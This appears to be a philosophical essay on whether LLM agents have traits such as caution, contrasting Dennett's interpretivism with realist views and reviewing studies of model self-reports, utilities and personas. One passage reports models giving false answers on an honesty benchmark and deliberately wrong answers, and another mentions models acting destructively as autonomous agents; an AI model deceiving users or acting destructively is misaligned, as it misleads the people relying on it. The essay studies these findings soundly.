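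Correlations of this kind compare agents with one another, so they can mislead someone testing a single agent. If forty agents all ask before about 95 percent of irreversible actions, asking before deletions may hardly correlate with asking before payments, because the agents barely differ, even though each one is easy to predict. A tester should use an agent's rates in each kind of situation to predict what it will do, and use correlations to learn whether "cautious" distinguishes it from other agents.

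Suppose the agent sometimes fails to ask. If the failures occur among deletions, payments and emails alike, and it still asks far more often before each of these than before harmless actions, an interpretivist can say that it has the trait and that the trait is noisy. If it nearly always asks before deletions and hardly ever before payments, it has a narrower trait, better described as "cautious about deleting data". If its record with deletions, payments and emails doesn't help predict what it will do about a web domain, the interpretivist should give up the claim of a general trait.

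In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider a similar question about beliefs and desires. They write that on interpretivism, which they call interpretationism, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive.

### What models say about themselves

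The easiest way to test for a trait is to ask the model whether it has it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) checked how well this works. They gave 12 models fine-tuned to follow instructions one questionnaire on self-regulation and another on the Big Five, the personality dimensions psychologists use most (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models then did tasks adapted from experiments on people. In one, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. In another, it answers a moral dilemma and then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion attached. A model that changes its answer to agree counts as sycophantic.

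Only about 24 percent of the links between a questionnaire trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The largest models did somewhat better, with 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3's figure was clearly above chance.

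Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. Questionnaire answers strongly predicted which models had received this instruction (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but sycophancy scores barely did (0.03). Telling a model to be agreeable seems mostly to change how it describes itself.

These results count strongly against inferring a trait from a questionnaire, but they are much weaker evidence that models have no traits. The study compares models' self-descriptions with their behavior, and a model could be sycophantic in every task even if its answers about agreeableness are worthless. The study also takes its expected directions from people, and a model's traits need not go together in the same way. The percentages for individual models depend on small differences between repeated runs of the same model. If a model fills in the questionnaire almost identically each time, there is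 little variation to correlate with anything, as with the forty agents that all ask 95 percent of the time. The study tested only non-reasoning models, so newer ones may describe themselves more accurately.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) moves the test closer to behavior by turning each questionnaire statement, such as "I am quick to express an opinion", into a situation in which the model advises a user and has to choose between two actions. The models' choices differed considerably from what they had said about themselves. But giving advice is only one kind of behavior, so an agent that tells users to make backups may not make any itself.

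Interpretivists count a questionnaire answer as behavior like any other, so on this view a model that always calls itself careful has at least the narrow trait of calling itself careful. The company has to check the log to find out whether the model also asks before deleting a database table.

### What agents do in tasks

Users report that agents built on different models differ in initiative, caution, verbosity and willingness to push back. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) looks for measurable features of agents' work that could explain these impressions. A feature counts only if it generalizes across tasks, which the study measures, following Epstein, by correlating tasks with each other. The study finds six stable factors that depend on the model. Two describe how the agent works (planful and deliberate), and four describe how it writes (talkative, responsible, energetic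 and absolutist).

This is better evidence for traits than any questionnaire, because it comes from agents doing real tasks. But the study kept only features that generalize, so it shows that some of what agents do is consistent across tasks, but not how much. The factors were also nearly unrelated to the models' self-descriptions. The average absolute correlation with the Big Five scores was 0.11, and even extraversion and "energetic", which sound like the same thing, correlated at only 0.07.

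Caution doesn't appear among the six factors, although users mention it. A deliberate agent may well ask more questions before deleting things, in which case "cautious" might add nothing to "deliberate". The company can check this with the previous section's test for redundant words.

Tests that only ask a model about a task can be misleading here too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in several areas of research. Models can explain how two players should take turns in a coordination game, then fail to take turns when they play it. They can also do well on a benchmark of moral dilemmas but behave destructively as autonomous agents with conflicting goals. So asking the agent what it would do if told to delete a customer table is a poor substitute for giving it that request, a working delete command and a copy of the database.

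### Reordering the questions

A model's answers may also depend on details that ought to be irrelevant, such as the order of the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave open-source models of many sizes a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, with the items in 250 different orders. The models answered on five-point scales. Their answers varied even though most of the experiments set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 for individual questions.

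If a model answers 4 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time, its answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 0.5 if it alternates between 3 and 4. Taken alone, variation of this size suggests that the trait is noisy rather than absent. Each Big Five score averages eight to ten items, so if the items varied independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per item would shrink to about 0.1 for the score.

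However, the items probably don't vary independently. The models answered them one after another in a single conversation, so shuffling the questions changed which answers came before each one. Tosato and colleagues note that shuffling has an effect only when the earlier answers are in the model's context. An unusual early answer could shift several later ones in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't remove that error.

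Three changes to the test did not reliably make models' answers more consistent. When models reasoned before answering, their answers usually varied more, apparently because they produced different justifications in different runs. Showing models the earlier questions and answers made those with fewer than 50 billion weights less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Rewriting the items to suit a language model ("Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects") did not significantly change the variation.

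Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behavior, but this goes well beyond their data because, as they acknowledge, they measured only self-reports. They also didn't give people the same questionnaire in 250 different orders for comparison. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) compares models with people. It had models play characters in conversations on different topics, then correlated the values each character expressed after one topic with those it expressed after another. Every model was less stable than people are, but all the models dated from 2024 or earlier.

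*PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that five repeated measurements of the same model hardly varied under neutral conditions, but that describing a location or an event to the model changed its scores. The changes were largest in systems that combine several model calls into an agent. In one of these, AutoGen, the coefficient for the change in conscientiousness was nearly −20 in several locations, compared with about −4 to −6 in another, CAMEL. The repeated measurements resemble Epstein's many days, and the changes of location resemble Mischel's different situations, so these results and Tosato's can both be right, although they seem to conflict at first. If AutoGen's scores drop in the same locations every time, they form an if-then profile, which an interpretivist can use, but the profile would still have to show up in the system's behavior as well as in its questionnaire answers.

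A steady score can also mislead. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing an assigned persona gave nearly the same self-reports at the eighteenth turn of a conversation as at the sixth, but observers' ratings of how strongly they expressed the persona fell, by up to 4 points for intense personas. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) raises a more general doubt about whether consistent answers reflect the trait a test is meant to measure. For example, a model that tends to agree with any statement will look consistent on every questionnaire where agreeing with most of the statements moves the score in the same direction.

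### One utility function for many choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) produced the most impressive compression of model behavior so far, which concerns preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

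They then fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the model values it. In their version each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are equal the result is 50 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the gap grows relative to the variances.

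Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and this function has only 1,000 parameters to predict them all. If it predicts choices on pairs left out of the fitting, it is a good candidate for a real pattern. Mazeika and colleagues found that its accuracy on such pairs rose with model size. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 percent.

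Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. These answers are stated choices, not actions, but they show that the pattern extends, with a fair amount of noise, beyond the question format that produced it.

The utilities also changed much less with wording than the personality scores did. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they correlated strongly across seven languages, with and without typing errors, and even when a long software engineering task came before the question. Aggregation probably explains part of the difference, since each utility summarizes comparisons with many other outcomes, each asked repeatedly and in both orders, so much of the noise cancels out.

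Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by country, ranking lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that such results can depend on the form of the question. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. The model again favored some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they used a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

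Mazeika and colleagues had considered a different form of indifference. They noticed that a model with no preference often picks "A" whichever option comes first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into 50 percent, so two outcomes should get equal utilities if a model is indifferent between them in this way. The ranking of countries is therefore hard to explain as a habit of picking "A". GPT-4o leans toward some countries when it has to choose, but not when it may decline.

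On Khan's reading, the question creates this preference. Another possibility is that models simply learn to say "No preference" about the value of lives, and that forced choices reveal a preference this answer hides. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. Testing the model in another kind of situation, such as dividing a limited supply of vaccines among countries, would help decide between these readings, but neither paper does this. Until someone does, an interpretivist should accept only the narrower description that GPT-4o ranks countries when it has to choose between lives.

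Khan's experiment covers one model and one set of outcomes, and it averages ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves, so it doesn't undermine the utility function as a whole. But the rest of Khan's paper gives further reasons to vary the format. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them to explain their reasoning first could change their preferences substantially. Khan and colleagues also grouped countries by only a few of six cultural dimensions, and the match with groups based on all six was close to chance for human data as well as for models.

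The agent's caution could depend on the available options in the same way. In a test where it can only delete a table or ask, it may ask every time. If it can also copy the table first, it may do that and then delete the original without asking. It would be odd to call it less cautious for that, but the first test would wrongly predict that it asks, so a test should offer the agent the same options it has in its job.

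### Beliefs that change and roles to play

When we judge a person's character, we assume most of their beliefs stay the same across situations. Someone who knew yesterday that the database had no backup will know it today, and if they delete it anyway, we call them reckless. But changing a language model's prompt can change its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes telling Google's model Gemini that it is Qwen, a model made by another company. Under ordinary questioning, Gemini kept saying it was Qwen, and the paper suggests that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

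A model may also read a described situation as a role to play. The same paper discusses a test from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in which the model is a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it included stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice. That looks more like writing a spy story than lying. When asked who would be likely to write such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users.

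The agent could fail a test of caution for the same reason. If a prompt tells it to play a reckless hacker and it then wipes a server without asking, it may only be continuing the story.

This reasoning is risky because a tester who excuses every failure as role-play can never find an agent reckless. The tester should decide in advance which scenarios count, as with the rules for classifying episodes. One option is to show the model the prompts outside the test, along with real ones for comparison, and ask whether it would expect to see them in real use. The researchers did this with MASK and found that most models rated most of its prompts as much less plausible than real ones. They warn that the question itself may draw the model's attention to how artificial a prompt is. Sampling real requests from the company's log also helps.

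Instructions about format can distort the result too. In another of the paper's examples, a user says that a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter, often followed by an explanation that it was deliberately disrupting his plan. A scorer who read only the letter would miss that explanation and record an attempt to deceive. Likewise, if a prompt tells an agent to output only commands, the agent cannot ask a question, so its failure to ask one is poor evidence of recklessness.

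Even when the agent does ask, a single case can't show what it is responding to. The paper compares models with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One can find out by checking whether it changes its approach when the owner is plainly skeptical. Such experiments are easy to run on models, because a tester can change one detail of a prompt and run it again. The company could ask its agent to delete a file that has a complete backup, and then to overwrite one that has none. If the agent asks about the first and not the second, it is responding to the word "delete" rather than to the risk of losing data, and the description "cautious about irreversible actions" will give wrong predictions wherever data can be lost in some other way.

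## Whether to require an internal cause: the realist arguments and the replies

Suppose the agent has passed both kinds of test, so calling it cautious shortens the company's log, and the description holds for payments and emails as well as deletions. A realist can accept this and still deny that the agent has the trait, because nobody has found anything inside it that causes it to ask questions. Realists have several reasons for requiring such a cause, but most concern beliefs or intelligence and need some adjustment to apply to traits.

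### Fodor: the pattern must also be inside

Jerry Fodor defended a view he called Intentional Realism. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, describes it as the claim that beliefs and desires are real states with definite contents that help to cause behavior. Fodor also thought that these states are sentences in an internal "language of thought". We can set out the demand that Dennett attributes to him in *Real Patterns* like this:

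1. Everyday talk of beliefs and desires predicts behavior well, though with errors.
2. The only good explanation is that an internal process follows the pattern exactly, and that slips, observers' mistakes and other disturbances obscure it.
3. So beliefs and desires are real only if the same pattern also appears in the brain, with less noise than in behavior.

The bar-code frames fit this picture because the program that printed them contained the pure pattern and added the noise afterward. The agent would fit it too if it had an internal state that was on for every irreversible action and off for every reversible one. The agent's 25 failures to ask would then come from later interference, such as an instruction to keep replies short.

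Dennett made a second set of frames by almost the opposite method. He started with black dots in five clusters, each densest along a central line and thinning out gradually on both sides, so the first frame has no edges. He then placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random spots on the frame, each time changing all three dots to the majority color.

This produces edges because each round pushes a column further toward the color it mostly has already. If each dot in a column is black with probability p, the majority of three dots is black with probability 3p² − 2p³. A column that starts 70 percent black becomes about 78 percent black after one round, 88 percent after two and 96 percent after three, while one that starts 30 percent black falls to about 22, 12 and 4 percent. These figures treat the dots as independent in every round, which is only roughly true. The result looks like a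 row of black bars with fairly sharp edges, although no step draws a bar or an edge.

A defender of Fodor could point out that Dennett put the five clusters in by hand, at regular intervals, so the spacing of the bars was part of the process from the start. That seems right, but the pattern in the output is still sharper than anything in the process that produced it, which the second premise rules out.

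Something similar could happen in the agent. Suppose four features of a request make the agent more likely to ask a question: the word "delete", a live system, a missing backup and a large number of people affected. Each feature adds 2 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the agent asks.

| Features present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent asks | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

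If most reversible requests have at most one of these features and most irreversible ones have three or four, the log will look as if the agent follows a rule about irreversibility, with some noise. Yet nothing inside this agent represents irreversibility, and the internal pattern is fuzzier than the one in the log.

The two kinds of process differ at the boundary. Dennett notes that his second method often puts an edge at dot 9 or 11 instead of 10, which the first method almost never does. He thinks it can be rational to ignore such differences and use the simplest description. That is reasonable for a manager who only needs to know how many questions to expect. However, an agent with a clean internal rule would correctly handle a request with exactly two of the four features, whereas the agent in the table would ask half the time. A tester who cares about such requests can add them to the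 test without examining the network's internals.

Dennett argues that behavior can be orderly even if nothing inside the agent spells out the order, because selection can favor a good rule without anybody writing it down. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although nothing in the bird represents them. Training could likewise reward an agent for asking at the right moments and leave behind many small adjustments that together produce this behavior. This case is close to what Robert Cummins calls inexplicit information.

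Looking inside wouldn't remove the need for behavioral evidence either. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) imagines giving people a 999-page true-false questionnaire. In 13 percent of the cases where they mark "p" and "if p then q" as true, they mark "q" as false. They may have believed the first two sentences and failed to draw the conclusion, or they may not have understood what they were marking. Dennett supposes that Fodor would look for the sentences in a "belief box" in their heads. But Dennett argues that researchers could tell the belief box from a store of memorized sentences only by assuming that the person is broadly rational. Similarly, engineers who found a state that switches on before deletions would have to check how it affects the agent's behavior before they could call it caution.

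None of this proves Fodor wrong about people, and Dennett doesn't claim that it does. In his review of Fodor, he even recommends realism as a research strategy. He notes that geneticists learned a great deal by treating genes as discrete units written in DNA, and that they could hardly have discovered where this view fails without first taking it seriously. Engineers can likewise look for a dedicated realizer of caution. If they find none, Fodor's explanation of the pattern becomes hard to defend, but the company can still predict the agent's questions.

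### Davidson, Rorty and Churchland

Dennett places three other philosophers on the same scale of realism as Fodor and himself. Donald Davidson is the closest to Dennett, though somewhat more of a realist. Both think that we find beliefs by interpreting behavior, and both accept that two interpretations can fit one person equally well. Davidson considers this as harmless as giving a temperature in either Fahrenheit or Celsius.

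Dennett thinks the two interpretations can differ in substance. He returns to the gamblers Brown and Jones, whose accounts of a woman named Ella agree on most things. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat it as one of the errors he expected to make, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. If both predict equally well over the long run, Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one of them right about what she really believes.

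Two people could disagree about the agent in this way. One calls it cautious about irreversible actions, the other calls it deferential to whoever is on duty, and both expect it to ask almost the same questions. Nobody can rerun Ella's life with one detail changed, but a tester can give the agent a hundred requests for which the two descriptions lead to different predictions. Dennett's indeterminacy is a problem for the tester only if neither description predicts the agent's responses better than the other.

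*Real Patterns* presents Richard Rorty as less of a realist than Dennett, holding that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders, and labels this view "irrealism". Dennett later conceded that the label was unfair to Rorty. He replies to the view, whoever holds it, by comparing belief talk with astrology, which also offers its followers an elaborate system of patterns. Dennett observes that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. A trait description has the same defect as astrology if it can't beat the base rate on held-out episodes.

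Paul Churchland, an eliminative materialist, denies that beliefs exist. He agrees that talk about beliefs predicts behavior remarkably well, but he expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will abandon the old one. Dennett grants that a more detailed description will predict more, but replies that it may take so much work to use that nobody would switch. For the agent, the rival would be a description in terms of activations. If engineers found one that let them predict the agent's questions much better than "cautious" does, with little extra effort, Churchland's prediction would have come true for that agent.

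### Whether a pattern can cause anything

A realist who stops requiring an inner copy of the pattern can still object that a pattern cannot explain behavior. "It asked because it is cautious" seems to name a cause. But if caution is only a pattern in the agent's questions, the questions are parts of it, and nothing can cause its own parts. So caution explains the questions only if it is also an internal state. Molière mocked a similar explanation, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

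Several readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought Dennett was admitting that beliefs have no causal powers. He answers in a footnote that this reading rests on too simple a notion of causation. He argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has already found a causal power, because an experimenter can vary something and observe a difference. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passersby in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the sign's color or typeface affects the size of the crowd much less than changing its meaning.

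Comparing the agent's responses to files with and without backups is an experiment of the same kind. It can show that the risk of losing data makes a difference to the agent's behavior, but not that caution does, because the agent was equally cautious throughout. To test whether caution makes a difference, someone would have to make the agent more or less cautious, perhaps by fine-tuning, and see whether its behavior with deletions, payments and emails changes together. Even then, a realist can say that the fine-tuning changed the weights and that the weights alone caused the change in behavior.

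The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit found a way to grant this last point and keep the explanation. In *Program Explanation* (1990) and related papers, they discuss cases such as a closed glass flask that cracks when the water in it boils. Particular molecules broke the glass by striking it, and the temperature of the water, though it struck nothing itself, made it almost certain that some molecules would hit hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs" for the crack, much as a computer program ensures that suitable electrical events will occur without being one of those events. We also learn from the temperature that if those molecules had missed, others would have broken the flask, which we couldn't learn from a list of the molecules that hit.

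Caution could program for the agent's questions in the same way. The phrase "permanently remove" may trigger a question on Monday, and the length of a mailing list may trigger one on Tuesday. Calling the agent cautious implies that if either had failed to do so, something else would probably have made it ask.

A realist will still find two things missing. One is a description of the trait that doesn't rely on its effects, just as physicists can say what temperature is without mentioning cracked flasks. The other is an informative explanation of the behavior. If "cautious" just means that the agent tends to ask questions, then it is true by definition that a cautious agent contains something that makes it ask, and this explains little more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue." An interpretivist can partly answer the second objection by inferring caution from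 other behavior, such as making backups and doing trial runs on copies, and using that to predict that the agent will ask questions.

The realist will also ask why we should expect the agent to reach its question by a second route when the first one fails. In the flask, the number of molecules guarantees a second route. But a single line in the agent's prompt may be responsible for every question, so deleting it would end them. We can't rule this out from the log if the line was there the whole time. The realist is therefore right to ask what produces the questions, though the answer need not be a dedicated realizer.

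### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's argument starts from a machine that behaves faultlessly and, in his view, plainly isn't intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he considers a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. The number of conversations that fit into an hour is enormous but finite. Programmers list all those in which one party's replies are sensible, and they store the list in the machine. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and types the next line from it. His argument runs as follows:

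1. The machine would respond as sensibly as an intelligent person to anything the user typed.
2. It isn't intelligent, because it only looks up lines that its programmers thought of.
3. So whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behavior, and behavior alone can't settle the matter.

The machine seems to pose a problem for interpretivism. Its replies are as easy to interpret as a person's, so interpretivism implies that it has the same beliefs as the person.

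In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) denies that we can settle anything by imagining intelligent behavior without the kind of processes that normally produce it. He compares this to asking physicists whether an object would be a magnet if it attracted iron but lacked the internal alignment that magnets have. They would reply that if they ever met such an object, they would have more important things to worry about than what to call it. Physicists rely on the two properties occurring together, and they don't care that we can imagine one without the other. Dennett thinks intelligent behavior and the processes that produce it go together in the same way.

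Dennett also denies that looking up answers is a sign of stupidity. Navigators use books of astronomical calculations that somebody did in advance. If we learned that Oscar Wilde lay awake composing witty replies for later use, we might admire him less, but they would still be his jokes. Dennett concludes that a table of clever answers would be evidence of an intelligent agent, although we might not know who the agent was.

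The size of the table supports his claim that we will never meet one. Even with a vocabulary of only a thousand words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible twenty-word requests. If only one in a billion made sense, the table would still need 10⁵¹ entries, several times the number of atoms in the earth, so no actual language model can work this way.

Dennett's reply is good advice about what to infer from an actual conversation, but it is weaker as a defense of interpretivism, because Block's machine only has to be possible to be a counterexample to a definition. Dennett doesn't want a definition that covers every conceivable case, but he accepts that a brain full of sawdust or jello couldn't sustain beliefs, because something in the brain has to change when the beliefs change. An interpretivist could make this kind of internal change a condition for having beliefs and add that stored conversations don't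 satisfy it. That would be only a small step toward realism, because the condition doesn't require a separate state for each belief.

Block's machine causes much less trouble for traits. If engineers could build such a lookup table for the agent, the agent would still ask before deleting customer data and seldom before renaming files, and "cautious" would describe and predict its behavior as well as before. Anyone who thinks caution requires weighing consequences should deny that this agent is cautious, but an interpretivist who takes caution to be only a lasting tendency can accept that it is.

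Smaller tables are a more practical worry, since a model might have memorized answers to common requests and have no method for answering others. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a general version of this worry with an experiment on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network first learned to answer every training example correctly but did badly on new ones, as a lookup table would. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on new examples too, and the researchers found that it had learned a general method and removed the memorized answers. The agent's tester can do the first half of this check by trying requests that are probably unlike any the agent has seen.

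### Ramsey, Stich and Garon: beliefs as separate causes

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that ordinary talk about beliefs assumes a special kind of internal cause, and that some connectionist networks lack causes of this kind. Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple connected units, and today's language models descend from such networks.

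One of their examples is Alice, who has two reasons to go to her office. She wants to send some email, and she wants to talk to her research assistant. Common sense allows that on a given morning she went because of the email, and that her belief about the assistant, which would have been reason enough, played no part. It also allows her to lose one of these beliefs and keep the other. Ramsey, Stich and Garon call states that can come, go and act separately in this way functionally discrete. Their argument has this form:

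1. Beliefs, as we ordinarily think of them, are functionally discrete causes of behavior.
2. A network with distributed storage keeps all its information in the same connections, so it contains no such causes.
3. So if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs.

To support the second premise, they trained a small network to judge 16 sentences, some true ("Dogs have fur") and some false ("Dogs have gills"). The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence went in as a string of 16 ones and zeros, and the output came close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. The network also correctly judged two sentences it had not seen in training, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". It had only 68 connections, and every answer depended on many of the same ones, so nobody could point to the connections that stored the information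 that dogs have fur.

They then trained a second network of the same design on these sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, so comparing them did not reveal a separate place where the new fact was stored. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that it makes no sense to ask which of the network's stored facts led to a particular answer.

Andy Clark replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked at the wrong level. Individual weights may mean nothing, he argued, but the activations of the hidden units often form clusters that match meaningful categories. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated such a reply and objected that activations change with every question, whereas people keep their beliefs while they think about something else. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel (1994) attacked the second premise. They offered a counterexample to the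 inference that, if information is stored together, all of it is active whenever any of it is.

An interpretivist can also reject the first premise. Dennett thinks that when we ascribe a belief, we indirectly measure something spread out through a person's dispositions, and the thing measured doesn't need a separate part for each possible result. But the example of Alice has some force against him, because we seem to understand the claim that she went only for the email.

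The same question can come up about traits. The agent asks before it pays an invoice on Friday. It may have asked because it is cautious, or because the invoice gave two different totals. If the tester corrects the totals and the agent still asks, the discrepancy wasn't necessary. The tester can then restore the conflicting totals and make the payment refundable. If the agent asks in both tests, either the discrepancy or the nonrefundable payment was enough, and the tester can't tell from the agent's behavior which one made it ask on Friday. A realist would say that there is a fact about this, which the tester could discover only by looking inside the network. An interpretivist may answer that there need not be such a fact, and that the company can predict everything it wants to without one.

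With distributed storage, adding one sentence about fish can change weights throughout a small network, so training the agent to stop asking before mass emails may also change how it handles payments. Research on the internals of large models has yet to settle whether they keep their traits separate. Until it does, the company should repeat the whole test after any fine-tuning, including the parts covering behavior it didn't mean to change.

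### Borsboom: what makes a test valid

Denny Borsboom, who works in psychometrics (the study of psychological measurement), argued with Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. A thermometer measures temperature because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. If the log is a test of caution, it is valid only if caution exists and causes the agent to ask. On Borsboom's account, anyone who trusts the log would then have to accept that the asking has an internal cause.

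The argument's weak point is its assumption that the log measures caution the way a thermometer measures temperature. A city is rainy if it rains there often. Each rain gauge must respond to rain, but meteorologists don't look for a state of raininess that causes the showers. The recorded days are a sample of the weather that "rainy" describes. If a trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way, the log is likewise a sample of the behavior that "cautious" describes. Borsboom's causal condition still applies to each entry, where "asked" must be recorded because the agent did ask. For the sample as a whole, the tester instead has to make sure that it represents the requests the company cares about.

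Questionnaires are different because no one is trying to predict whether a model will call itself careful. They are useful only if whatever makes a model behave carefully also affects how it describes itself. By Borsboom's standard, the questionnaire in Han and colleagues' study was not a valid test of sycophancy, since telling models to be agreeable changed their answers but hardly changed how sycophantic they were. An interpretivist should reach the same conclusion.

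Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden also warned in 2003 against inferring mechanisms inside each person from differences between people. A single factor may account for how a thousand people differ on a set of questions even though nothing inside any one person corresponds to it. Similarly, if a study comparing agents built on different models finds that they differ along a dimension called "deliberate", it doesn't follow that each agent contains an internal setting for deliberateness.

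Borsboom himself later developed an alternative to the common cause. In his network theory of mental disorders, the symptoms of depression can cause each other. Someone who sleeps badly is tired the next day, can't concentrate, falls behind at work and lies awake worrying about it. The symptoms occur together, and doctors can make predictions from the diagnosis, even if no separate state called depression produces them all. Angélique Cramer and colleagues (2012) extended this idea to normal personality. If they are right, the symptoms or habits still have causes, but a trait word can be useful without naming one of them. A questionnaire about such a trait fails Borsboom's test of validity as a measure of a common cause, even if it remains useful for prediction.

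### Two recent arguments about language models

Recent philosophers disagree about how far the realist demand for an internal cause should apply to language models. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), argues that interpretivism attributes mental states too freely. Saying that a robot vacuum wants to clean an apartment may fit its behavior, but he thinks it doesn't describe what happens inside the machine. People evolved the ability to infer mental states among creatures with brains like their own, so he thinks it gives wrong results when a fluent program triggers it. Words such as "belief" and "emotion" add to the problem because philosophers and psychologists don't agree on what these words mean even for people.

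DeVita also objects to Chalmers's quasi-beliefs. He considers them hollow and fears that people who use the concept will overlook computational states in these systems that have no human counterpart. He proposes to describe the systems with "cognitive graphs", which avoid psychological words. A K-state, which replaces knowledge, links a query to an information base and then to a single correct output. A B-state, which resembles belief, adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. A D-state, which resembles desire, ranks the possible outputs by how well they serve a goal.

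The graphs avoid the loaded words, but they don't supply the internal causes that DeVita finds missing from interpretivism. Block's machine takes in a query, consults an information base and produces an output, so it seems to qualify for a K-state. DeVita even writes that a system with one of these states "must be interpretable" as handling information in this way, and he leaves it to experimenters to connect the graphs with what happens inside actual models. His warning about words is easier to follow for traits. Anyone who worries that "cautious" suggests an anxious mind can say "asks before irreversible actions" and lose little, though that phrase leaves out the backups and trial runs that "cautious" might also cover.

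Goldstein and Levinstein are more sympathetic to the idea of minds in language models. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue directly from what models can do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, to the conclusion that models have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein contrast this with their own approach, which is to check whether models meet the conditions that existing theories place on mental representation. One of these is Fodor's condition that a representation must have causal powers of its own.

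Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that reads the network's activations, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time.

A realist shouldn't be satisfied that a probe can read the board from the network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the activations might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that list. The network itself would then never use a representation of the board. So the researchers changed the activations to correspond to a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the network uses what the probe found.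 Dennett asks for the same manipulation in the case of the "Free Lunch" sign, but here the researchers applied it to an internal state.

Fodor also required representations to influence behavior in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and the evidence that they do so in language models is more mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein note that Othello-GPT can predict moves even for boards that no legal game could reach, but that some of its success seems to come from a collection of rules of thumb. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but are less sure whether the models have dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires also require.

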